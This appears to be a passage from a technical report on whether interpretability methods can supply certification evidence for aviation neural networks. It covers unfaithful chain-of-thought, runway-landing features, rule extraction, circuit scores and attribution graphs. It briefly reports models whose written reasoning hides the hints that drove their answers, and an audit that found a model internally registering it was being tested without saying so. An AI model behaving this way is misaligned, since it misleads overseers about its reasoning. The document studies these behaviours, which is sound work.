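Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can look like a much better explanation. A reviewer might see such text in a system that advises controllers, or in an AI tool that helped prepare the applicant's evidence.

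In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested how complete this reasoning is in 12 models with publicly available weights. Young added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion that the user preferred a certain answer, and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. A keyword count across all models found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A reviewer who sees only the explanation in the final answer may therefore miss much of what the working text contains.

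*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds that the problem also occurs with ordinary questions that contain no planted hints. Leading models of the time often seemed to settle on an answer because of an unstated bias and then write reasoning to fit it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that stated reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability.

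Zaman and Srivastava reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false. In some models, more than half of the reasoning labelled unfaithful was faithful by other measures. This is a fair defence of the text as a partial account, but it does not help a certifier who needs to show that nothing in the network lacks a requirement, because the omitted influence could be an unintended function.

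To test a model's stated reasoning, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, identify internal concepts that are active both when the model reasons in writing and when it answers directly, then suppress them and measure how much the probability of the answer falls. They find that a close match between the concepts active in the two cases does not reliably show that those concepts drive the answer. A reviewer without access to the model's internals can still change a fact that the reasoning presents as decisive and see whether the answer changes.

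## Linking a requirement to features inside a network: a runway-landing example

A heat map links pixels to a network's output without showing the computation between them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) try to explain part of that computation for a network that helps an aircraft land. They break the network's internal activity into 512 features and calculate how each one enters its last step. They have not yet shown that these are the features a requirement calls for, or that removing them would change the output.

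### Four points in an image

The network receives a camera image taken on approach and has to locate four points on the runway, such as its corners. Other software can then compare these points with the runway's known geometry to calculate the camera's position. The runway may be several kilometres away and fewer than ten pixels wide, so small errors matter. According to Valentin and colleagues, an error of more than two pixels can make the estimated position wrong by hundreds of metres, mainly along the line of approach.

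The example uses LARDv2, a collection of approach images from the X-Plane flight simulator, Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps. Each image is cropped so that the runway is in the frame, because the example assumes that an earlier stage of the landing system has already found it.

The network is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches, here 16 × 16 = 256 of them, and processes them together. For each patch, the network computes 384 numbers, called an embedding. A short final step, the head, turns the 256 embeddings into four points. For each point, the head scores every patch by multiplying its 384 numbers by 384 weights and adding up the products. It converts the 256 scores into shares that add up to 1, then uses the shares to average the positions of the patch centres. If one patch gets a share of 0.7 and its right-hand neighbour gets 0.3, the estimated point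 lies three-tenths of the way from the first centre to the second.

The head has only 4 × 384 = 1,536 weights. Valentin and colleagues kept it small so that the embeddings would have to contain nearly everything the answer depends on.

### Splitting an embedding into directions

One of the 384 numbers on its own rarely has a clear meaning, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated patterns. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are particular combinations of the numbers. Dictionary learning finds a set of directions and describes each embedding as a sum of a few of them:

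z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂, with at most eight of the x's different from zero

Here z is the embedding, the d's are the directions, and each x is the strength of one direction in this patch. The embedding of a patch at the start of the runway might be 2.1 times a direction for painted stripes plus 0.8 times a direction for the edge of the tarmac, plus a few smaller terms.

To find the directions, Valentin and colleagues use an algorithm called K-SVD, which minimises the total squared error

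‖Z − DX‖²

where the columns of Z are the embeddings, the columns of D are the directions, and each column of X holds the strengths for one embedding. K-SVD alternates between two steps. It first keeps the directions fixed and picks the few that best fit each embedding, then adjusts the directions to reduce the remaining error. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a common alternative to an aircraft image classifier. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns both the directions and the strengths.

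The 512 directions reproduce over 90% of the variance in the landing network's embeddings, but Valentin and colleagues measured this only on the embeddings they used for the fit and similar ones they held back. From each of 47,472 test images, they took one summary embedding and the embeddings of the four patches with the most weight in the head, fewer than 2% of the image's 256 patches. They left out the other patches because background would have dominated the fit. They then use the same directions to describe all 12 million patches, without reporting how well the directions fit that full set.

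### Sorting the directions by image source

Valentin and colleagues want to separate "contentful" directions, which represent the runway scene, from "stylistic" ones, which represent the look of a particular image source. For each direction, they calculate the percentage of each source's patches in which it is active, then divide the standard deviation of the four sources' percentages by their mean.

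A direction active in 4%, 5%, 4% and 5% of patches would have a ratio of about 0.1. One active in 12% of the X-Plane patches and nowhere else would have a ratio of about 1.7. Valentin and colleagues label the half of the directions with the lower ratios contentful and the other half stylistic.

Half of the directions are therefore contentful by definition, and would be even in a network that had learned nothing about runways. The image patches that most strongly activate each direction give the labels some support. For four contentful directions they show threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines, and for four stylistic directions they show textures and rendering artefacts. But these eight directions are a "slightly curated" selection from 512.

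A more basic weakness of the sorting method is that it detects what the four sources have in common, which may not be what the task requires. Valentin and colleagues give the example of clear skies, which would count as contentful if all four sources had them. If a hangar beside the runway appeared in all four, a direction representing it would also count as contentful, and a network that used the hangar to find the runway could pass this check.

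### Scoring the head's reliance

To measure how much the head relies on direction j, Valentin and colleagues multiply two factors:

score of direction j = ‖W dⱼ‖ × average of |xⱼ|

W contains the head's weights, so the first factor is how strongly the head responds to the direction. The second is the direction's average strength over all patches, counting patches where it is inactive as zero. Contentful directions account for 81.7% of the total score, with a spread of 5.4 points over five training runs.

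That looks high next to 50%, but 50% is the wrong comparison. A direction that is active often gets a higher score, and a direction confined to one image source is inactive in the other three. Suppose that the head responds equally to every direction and that all of them are equally strong when active. Let each contentful direction be active in 2% of patches from every source, and each stylistic direction in 2% of patches from one source only. If the sources are the same size, a stylistic direction's score is a quarter of a contentful one's, and the contentful share is

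1 / (1 + 1/4) = 80%

The head in this example has no preference. Real directions will not follow the pattern so neatly, but the way Valentin and colleagues sorted the directions could account for much of the 81.7%. A reviewer could check this by asking for the score to be recomputed with random weights in the head.

The score can also be high for a direction that has no effect. If a direction is equally strong in all 256 patches, it changes every patch's score by the same amount, so the shares stay the same and the four points do not move.

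An experiment by Valentin and colleagues gives another reason for doubt. They trained two versions of the same network, one starting from weights pretrained on a large general image collection and the other from random weights.

| | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on contentful directions | 81.7% | 79.8% |
| Median error | 1.91 pixels | 3.19 pixels |
| Mean error | 4.39 pixels | 7.45 pixels |

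The paper acknowledges that the two networks' reliance scores are statistically indistinguishable and cannot explain the gap in accuracy. A certifier could not tell from the scores which network was fit for use.

They did not run a causal test and left the removal of individual directions to future work. Such a test would take little computation in the head. An engineer could subtract xⱼdⱼ from every embedding, run the head again and measure how far the four points move. If removing every stylistic direction barely moved the points, that would be much better evidence than the reliance score.

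### A monitor that looks for missing features

Valentin and colleagues also use the directions to build a monitor. An image can be within the ODD, and the output can look plausible, even though the network has failed to pick out the runway. They call such an image "out of model scope".

The monitor averages the embeddings using the head's own shares, breaks the result into at most eight directions, and records which ones are present. It starts from a negative total, adds a fixed weight for each direction present, and converts the sum into a probability that the image is in scope. No weight can be negative, so the presence of a direction can never lower that probability. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, leaving about 34 directions in the version that Valentin and colleagues highlight.

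This version reaches an AUROC of 0.96, which means the monitor correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of one in-scope and one out-of-scope image 96% of the time. But the out-of-scope images are artificial crops of the same pictures with all four runway corners outside the frame, so the network could not have found them. The monitor's real task is harder: it has to detect when the runway is in view and the network fails to locate it correctly. The test contains no set of such cases, so the result doesn't show whether the monitor would flag an image of a wet runway in low sun where the network placed the four corners twenty pixels off.

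About 22% of the 34 selected directions (seven or eight) are stylistic. These directions can only raise the monitor's confidence, so the monitor may accept an image partly because the image has the texture of a familiar source.

### The study as a trace table

The table sets the study out as a chain from requirement to output, and then back from the features to the requirement.

| Link | What the study provides | What is missing |
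|---|---|---|
| Landing requirement to error limit | Measured errors, and a warning about errors above two pixels | A limit derived from the landing system's requirements |
| Error limit to the features the network should use | Nothing | A list of these features, written before training |
| Image to embeddings | Nothing | An account of the earlier layers, which contain nearly all the weights |
| Embeddings to directions | Over 90% of variance for the patches with the most weight | The remaining variance, the other patches, and stability after retraining |
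| Directions to their meaning | Pictures for eight directions | Checked meanings for the other 504 |
| Directions to the four points | The head's arithmetic and a reliance score | A test that removes directions |
| Each direction back to a requirement | A label, contentful or stylistic | A reason for each direction to be there |

The most serious gap is that nobody wrote a list of features before training. For the gear warning, the requirement came first, so a reviewer could check whether the code matched it. Here, the labels only describe what training happened to produce. Valentin and colleagues say that certification-ready evidence would need a formal specification of which directions should be contentful.

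For example, a requirement to locate runway corners does not mention the horizon, yet Valentin and colleagues treat horizon lines as relevant to the task. An engineer could record the use of the horizon as a derived requirement or treat it as an unintended function, but without a specification, engineers do not have to decide between the two.

The last row relates to the second use of traceability, which is to show that every part of a system has a requirement. Stylistic directions account for 18.3% of the head's reliance score, but none of them traces to a requirement. In conventional software, code without a requirement would be a certification finding.

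### What EASA means by "situation representation"

Valentin and colleagues present their work as evidence required by EASA's guidance. They cite objectives HF-01, HF-03 and HF-05 of Issue 02 as the basis for monitoring a model's "situation representation", which they take to mean the features a network computes between input and output.

EASA uses "situation representation" differently, to mean "the machine equivalent of situation awareness", and chose the term to avoid personifying AI. The representation covers the state of the environment, the system and the user, and the system should be able to project from it into the near future. Objectives HF-03 and HF-05 are in EASA's section on human-AI teaming and apply to Level 2B systems, which work with a person towards a common goal and can reassign tasks along the way. Under HF-03, the system should be able to share its situation representation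 with the user. Under HF-05, it should be able to recognise a poor strategy and argue for a better one.

An embedding of a runway image contains no information about the pilot's state, and a network that only estimates four points is not a Level 2B system. None of the three objectives requires a monitor on a network's internal features, and EASA's separate monitoring objectives cover inputs, outputs and confidence. An applicant with this kind of evidence would do better to submit it under EXP-02 and EXP-03, as an explanation for engineers and certifiers.

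### Rules that link neurons to a stated property

Another group, led by Gopinath and Păsăreanu, starts from a statement written by an engineer and looks for the neurons associated with it. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced their method, and *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes the current tool. The tool runs a network on many inputs and records the neurons' values in one layer and whether the statement holds for each input. It then fits a decision tree and keeps only the branches on which all the examples agree. Each remaining branch becomes a rule of the form "if these neurons have these values, the statement holds".

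In *Case Study*, Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues applied this to an industrial partner's network for keeping aircraft on the centreline while taxiing. Under one rule, if five particular neurons are off, the network's estimate of the distance from the centreline is within a metre of the truth. This held for all 1,792 images, out of 13,885, in which those neurons were off. They could only check such rules statistically, because the network was too complex for the available proof software.

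They did obtain proofs for a smaller network with the same layer sizes as Paul and colleagues' runway alignment network. For 33 of 111 image sequences, they proved that the estimated distance would stay within 10 metres for every input in a region around the sequence that matched the pattern. These proofs limit the estimate but cannot show that it is correct, because nobody has the true position for every possible image in the region.

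A reviewer should also ask how large the region is. When a proof fails, the Prophecy tool tries again with a smaller region, which can shrink to a single image, for which the proof is bound to succeed. In a favourable case, Gopinath and colleagues proved a rule for recognising the handwritten digit 5 in 15 seconds without shrinking the region. The rule's pattern matched 78% of the relevant test images, so the proof gives no assurance about the rest.

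### Rules for named features

In a variant called Feature-Guided Analysis, the statement concerns something in the image, such as a visible centreline. The engineer can take these features from the requirements, which supplies the link missing from Valentin and colleagues' work. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025) lists the original results for a taxiing network and a road-scene detector, and adds new results for handwritten digits and lymphoma images. Precision is the share of rule-matching images that contain the feature, and recall is the share of images with the feature that match the rule.

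| Feature | Conditions in the rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing: centreline present | 4 | 93% | 100% |
| Taxiing: shadow present | 3 | 100% | 69% |
| Taxiing: aircraft on the centreline | 6 | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| Road scenes, average | 18 | 74% | 32% |
| Digits, average | 23 | 99.6% | 60% |
| Lymphoma, average | 14 | 99.4% | 46% |

Some of these links are short enough for a reviewer to read, but the rule for an aircraft on the centreline is wrong far more often than it is right. Formica and colleagues could not repeat the taxiing experiment, because the network belongs to Boeing. Their own precision is higher, but this is less impressive because their features are the classes that the networks were trained to output, or combinations of those classes, and neurons near the output should predict those well. Shadows are harder to predict, because the taxiing network has no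 output for them.

When Formica and colleagues retrained the lymphoma network on different portions of the data, average recall on test images varied by up to 22.6 percentage points. An applicant would therefore have to extract and check the rules again after each retraining.

Even a precise rule shows only that certain neuron values accompany a feature. Showing that the network uses those values to produce its output would again require intervening on the neurons.

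These rules can also serve as monitors. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) extracts rules for cases where the taxiing network exceeds its error limits. One rule matched 755 of 5,554 images, and the network exceeded its limits on all 755. Such a rule is closer to what a certifier needs than a test on images without a runway, though the 755 images come from the same set that produced the rule. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) instead uses a model trained on images and text to describe a vision network's correct and incorrect runs in human concepts, then compares new inputs with both descriptions.

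Larger networks are more difficult. Gopinath and colleagues tried Prophecy on CLIP, recording 263,168 neuron values for each of 497 images of cars and trucks. On new images, their rule for correct answers had a precision of 67%, and their rule for wrong answers only 36%. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims for stronger evidence by searching, with provable guarantees, for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. Its test cases include a taxiing network, but that network's images are only 27 by 54 pixels.

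## Measuring how much of a network an internal account covers

Researchers can test whether an internal account of a network is right about a particular behaviour. They are much worse at measuring how much the account leaves out, and for large models it leaves out most of the computation. This makes the account less useful for the second purpose of traceability, which is to show that no part of the network lacks a requirement.

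### Changing the network to test a claim

Gopinath and colleagues extract their rules from neuron values by observation alone. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) distinguishes such methods from interventions, in which a researcher changes part of the network and measures the effect.

The researcher first picks a candidate, which may be a single feature or a circuit (the components said to do a particular job). There are two common ways to intervene on it.

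Ablation removes a component's contribution. The simplest method is to set the component's value to zero, but some components are never zero in normal operation, so the network may fail only because the value is abnormal. Many researchers use the component's average value instead.

Patching replaces a component's value with the one it had on another input. For a runway network, an engineer could render two images that differ only in the aircraft's distance from the centreline, run the network on both, and copy the candidate component's values from the second run into the first. If the component encodes the distance, the network's distance estimate should change to match the second image, and its heading estimate should stay the same.

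*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. The model answers Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers suppressed features that seemed to represent Texas and activated California features they had found using a question about Oakland. The model then answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model identifies the state before the capital, although the researchers also found a shortcut that skips this step.

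Interventions can also mislead, because they may put the network in a state that never occurs in ordinary use and so activate a pathway that normally does nothing. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over this problem, in which the defenders of one method replied that its explanations still let researchers predict and control the model.

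### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers commonly judge a circuit by three scores:

| Score | What the researcher compares | What the score averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The circuit on its own and the whole network | The test inputs |
| Completeness | The circuit and the whole network, after removing the same circuit components from both | The test inputs, for each choice of components to remove |
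| Minimality | The circuit with and without each of its components | The test inputs, for each component |

A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the whole network, and complete if it still does so when the same components are removed from both. It is minimal if removing any one component changes its behavior, even if only after certain others have been removed. A full check of completeness requires removing every possible subset of the circuit's components in turn. A circuit with 30 components has about a billion subsets, so researchers usually test only some of them.

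One way to score faithfulness is to compare average performance, but a circuit and a network can both be right 90% of the time and make their mistakes on different inputs. Méloux and colleagues use a stricter measure, the circuit error, which is the share of inputs on which the two disagree:

circuit error = 1 − (inputs with the same output / all test inputs)

The gear warning shows how the scores work. Take a network with three neurons between its inputs and its output:

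A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

F = 1 if the maintenance flag is set, and 0 otherwise

output = A + B − 2F

A positive output sounds the warning. No requirement mentions the flag, so the test inputs are the eight combinations of gear, altitude and thrust with the flag unset.

A circuit containing only neuron A reproduces the network's answer on all eight inputs, so its circuit error is zero. But it is not complete, because if an engineer removes A from both the circuit and the network, the network still sounds the warning through B while the circuit stays silent. The circuit made of A and B is complete, because it responds to every removal in the same way as the network. It is also minimal, since each neuron affects the output once the other is removed.

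A and B therefore score perfectly on all three measures, but the account still misses the unintended function. When the flag is set, F silences a warning that should sound. The scores cannot detect this because F is zero on every test input. In a network that separates functions this cleanly, an engineer could find F by listing the neurons that never became active during testing, much as a coverage report lists unexecuted statements. In a trained network, the unwanted behaviour would more likely share its neurons with wanted behaviour, so the list would not help.

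### What Anthropic's attribution graphs covered

Anthropic's attribution graphs are some of the most detailed accounts of a large model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. The researchers train a readable substitute for the layers that process each word. The substitute is built from up to 30 million features, of which only a few hundred are active at a time. For a single prompt, they then graph how the active features influence each other and the model's next word.

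Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. They add that the examples they publish are successes, and that even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure is a rough success rate for a research team and does not measure how much of the model anyone understands.

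Ameisen and colleagues give firmer numbers. For a small 18-layer language model, the substitute's most likely next word matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, excluding prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. The average error in reconstructing the original's internal activity was about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

To study a particular prompt, researchers add the activity that the substitute model misses as "error nodes", which have no interpretation and no traceable origin. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original network on that prompt. This agreement is not evidence of the substitute's faithfulness, because the correction guarantees it.

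The full graphs are too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them. They also compute a completeness score, different from the circuit score of the same name, which measures how much of the influence on the graph's important nodes comes from interpretable features. For one prompt about an acronym, the score fell from 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes to 0.70 for one with 55 nodes and 0.58 for one with 27 nodes, which was small enough for a reviewer to read in one sitting.

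They then checked the graphs by intervening on the original model. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. The graphs predicted effects reasonably well one layer after an intervention but much worse over many layers. The checks on individual cases were also fairly lenient, because the researchers usually changed several features at once, tried several layers and reported the layer with the largest effect. A certifier would want the applicant to choose the layer in advance.

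The 2025 method's graphs take as given which earlier words the model attends to, a gap that later work has partly filled. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model chose B because something had marked B as correct, but not how the model had determined that 1945 was the right year. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) traces attention in a related case. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-choice questions without error, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when each question came with a statement that the user meant harm. The researchers found a feature related to refusal that turned the model's attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing this feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%, which leaves about nine errors unexplained. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

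### What sparse decompositions leave out

Attribution graphs, like sparse autoencoders, depend on splitting a network's activity into a few active features. The split is never exact, and the remainder can matter a great deal. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing one layer's activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction usually reduced a language model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

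A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the features are the right ones, either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tests sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features are known. Three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The directions in the runway-landing study explain over 90% of the variance in selected patches, but the artificial-data result is a reason not to treat that figure as evidence that they are the network's own features.

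Sparse autoencoders have also done worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted directly to a network's internal activity. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found this when they tested both on detecting harmful intent in users' messages, including messages unlike those used for training. The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority as a result.

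A linear probe can only look for something that an engineer has already named, such as a runway marking. A search for unintended functions must also find things that nobody thought to name, and sparse autoencoders might have an advantage there. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple baselines gave similar results even at identifying spurious correlations, like the one with the hangar's shadow. An applicant who offers sparse autoencoder features should therefore show what they add to a linear probe or a plain comparison of images.

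Some researchers now think individual neurons were readable all along. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (roughly, a neuron's positive and negative responses counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. In an image classifier with an improved design, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.

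If these estimates hold up, they remove one of the main reasons for using sparse autoencoders. However, Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. The percentages also count neurons rather than behaviour, so a reviewer could know the main job of 97% of the neurons without knowing how they combine to produce an output. An unintended function could also depend on the other 3%.

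*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. As detectors of harmful text, neurons usually performed worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were more useful for comparing a model before and after further training, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Such comparisons could help with the fourth use of traceability, finding where a change has its effect.

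### Many circuits for one behaviour

Méloux and colleagues tested whether the usual criteria identify only one circuit for a given behaviour. They trained a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons each and one output to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. The network is small enough for a computer to test every possible circuit.

They found 85 circuits with zero circuit error. They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a sequence of logic gates that matched its neurons' activity, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. Most of these readings are incompatible with each other because they involve different steps or place the same steps in different neurons.

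Méloux and colleagues started with two algorithms for computing XOR and searched for neurons that could be carrying out the steps. They tested each match by patching, and counted it as perfect if changing a step in the algorithm and changing the matching neurons always had the same effect on the output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. This is troubling for certification, where engineers would start from a requirement and look for the neurons that implement it. Even a perfect match would not show that the network computes its answer in the way they specified.

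Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it helps people predict and control the network. An engineer looking for the cause of a fault can use any account that leads to a successful repair. But to show where a change will have its effect, the engineer needs to know which neurons the network relies on, and two incompatible accounts could point to different neurons.

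Redundancy explains part of the result. In the gear-warning network, A and B are each a perfect circuit alone, but a completeness test shows that the full account needs both. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria of this kind, under which an explanation must account for every part of the network or justify leaving it out. This is close to the certification requirement that no code should exist without a reason. They expect that preferring the simplest circuit would not be enough, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

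### Research aims after the search for complete accounts

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the Google DeepMind team's shift from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to methods that directly help with safety problems. Anthropic's team followed a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it used to aim at fully understanding a model's mechanisms but now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within 18 months.

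Lindsey says that a complete account has proved difficult, but also gives two reasons that have little to do with feasibility. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors need to look inside them, and Anthropic needs to investigate cases of unwanted behaviour. Translating a model's internal activity into text has proved easier, and Anthropic uses tools that do this in its monitoring, although they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

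*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one tool of this kind. One language model describes a network's internal activity in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. A certifier would need similar confirmation for each description an applicant relied on.

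*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), sets out eight requirements for an auditing process. In this process, experts in the application define the safety properties, and technical auditors find and test the relevant circuits. Someone then translates the results into the experts' terms, with an estimate of coverage. After any correction, the auditors check that it lasts and has no side effects.

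According to the paper, current methods fail two of the eight requirements. They cannot find circuits automatically in large models, and they cannot faithfully translate an explanation into the experts' concepts while stating how much of the network it covers. The second failure is more serious for an aviation applicant. The applicant's network may be small enough to search by hand, but EASA's goal of showing the absence of unintended behaviours depends on knowing how much of the network has been explained.

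In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues also list incompleteness among the field's open problems. They propose a common five-dimension framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms and warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence. They treat mechanistic interpretability as one method among many, to be combined with tests of behaviour.

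### 108 unexplained frames an hour

Suppose that an applicant has an account of a camera network that is valid for 99.9% of frames. At 30 frames a second, the network processes

30 × 3,600 = 108,000 frames an hour

so the account fails on 0.1% of these, or 108 frames an hour. The network's output on those frames may still be correct, but nobody can say how the network arrived at it.

The 108 frames are probably clustered, because consecutive frames look much alike and an account that fails on one will often fail on the next. All 108 could fall in a single 3.6-second stretch, perhaps when low sun reflects off a wet runway just before touchdown. A score averaged over the whole flight weights those seconds the same as any others.

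An average can also conceal how badly an account fails. Imagine a circuit whose distance estimate differs from the network's by 0.1 metres on 99.9% of frames and by 20 metres on the rest. The average difference is

0.999 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 20 ≈ 0.12 metres

A circuit that always differs by 0.12 metres would get the same score, even though a pilot would never notice that error but would almost certainly notice one of 20 metres.

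An account whose validity rests on sampled frames has the same limit as testing, because strong claims require an impractical number of frames. By the formula used for failure-free hours of operation, an applicant needs about 3,000 independent frames without a failure to claim, with 95% confidence, that the account holds for 99.9% of frames. To claim no more than one unexplained frame in a billion hours, the applicant would need about 3 × 10¹⁴ frames.

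Unintended functions are an even harder problem, because they may depend on inputs missing from the sample. The maintenance flag was one example. Ameisen and colleagues give another from a real model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused a request, written in jumbled capital letters, for password-stealing software. Almost all the graph's nodes for the jumbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. The graph was least complete for an unusual input, the kind a safety reviewer would most want explained.

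An applicant can make a coverage score more informative by reporting it separately for each condition in the ODD, along with the worst result in each. The applicant should also submit the frames on which the account failed. A reviewer could then examine each group of unexplained frames, as software engineers examine each unexecuted statement in a coverage report.

### Whether small avionics networks are easier

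Most of this evidence comes from language models, which handle almost any text. An avionics network may do one job with a few thousand weights, so the poor results may not apply to it.

Some evidence supports this. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers below 100, a task with only 10,000 possible questions. They could record exactly when each feature was active across the whole task, which exposed mistakes in labels based on examples alone. One feature they had labelled as representing sums that end in 5 actually represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to Goodfire's work, also ties the difficulty to the range of inputs, which would favour a network that sees only runways.

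A full check of this kind could work for Christensen and colleagues' collision-avoidance networks, whose inputs are a few named quantities on a fixed grid. It is impossible for a network that takes camera images, because even a 128-pixel image with 256 levels of brightness has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions.

Méloux and colleagues found that none of their small networks had exactly one circuit interpretation, even though the networks were far smaller than anything an aircraft would carry. When they widened the two middle layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more tasks at once, up to about four, reduced the number, so single-task networks tend to have more interpretations, at least for these simple logic problems. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found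 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Paul and colleagues' runway alignment network lies between these toy networks and a full camera system. It has only 32 neurons between its input and its output, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible subsets of them. A computer could plausibly test them all on a sample of images. Choosing among the individual connections, as Méloux and colleagues do, would still leave too many subsets to test.

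The arithmetic can also be described completely. If the neurons use ReLU, each one either passes on its sum or outputs zero, so for any given image the estimated distance is exactly a weighted sum of the 128 pixels plus a constant. An engineer can calculate those weights, and the resulting account includes every neuron and has no error. But it consists of 128 numbers attached to pixels, with none labelled "centreline" or "hangar", and the numbers can change when a different image switches a neuron on or off. For a small network, covering the computation is no longer the main difficulty, but someone still has to connect it to a requirement.

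A network's small size may even make this harder. Cammarata trained versions of the improved image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that all were broadly readable, but neurons in the smaller versions represented coarser concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car. By the same logic, a small runway network might have a single straight-edge neuron that responds to the centreline, the side of the runway and the hangar's shadow.

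For a network of this size, a certifier could still ask for much more than a few selected examples. Ablating each of the 32 neurons under Paul and colleagues' four test conditions would take 128 experiments, few enough to repeat after every retraining. The results could show which neurons matter most for the poor estimates at night and whether a repair has affected the daytime estimates, but they would not reveal how the network responds to something that appears in none of the images.

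## Building or proving networks so that they can be reviewed against a specification

Developers can sometimes avoid explaining a finished network by building a model whose parts people can read, or by proving that a network's outputs meet a specification without interpreting its weights. Readable models restore some of the links between requirements and implementation, though they are often less accurate or need more computing power. A proof can make those links unnecessary, but only if the specification gives the right output for every input. Engineers had such a specification for aircraft collision avoidance.

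### Turning a network into a decision tree

A decision tree reaches its output through yes-or-no questions about named inputs, such as whether an obstacle is closer than 500 metres. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduces VIPER, a method for deriving such a tree from a network. After the network has learned a task by trial and error, VIPER records the action the network would take in many situations and fits a tree to those records. The trees earned a perfect reward on the paper's control tasks. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later showed that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

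Decision trees for harder tasks can be very large. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) derives trees from networks with 50 inputs. A tree with at most 15 tests on any path contains about 1,800 tests in all, and one with at most 20 on any path contains about 4,200.

If the tree replaces the network in service, structural coverage becomes meaningful again. The smaller tree has about 1,801 endpoints, so engineers need at least that many tests to reach them all. If no requirements-based test reaches an endpoint, engineers can trace the gap to specific conditions, as with the maintenance flag. But the thresholds still come from training, so a reviewer may see that the tree changes its action at 412 metres and find no requirement that explains the number.

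If the network stays in service, the tree only imitates it and is the kind of explanation Rudin objects to. The 2026 paper measures fidelity as the share of 20,000 held-out situations in which the tree and the network choose the same action.

### Concept layers that carry more than their names suggest

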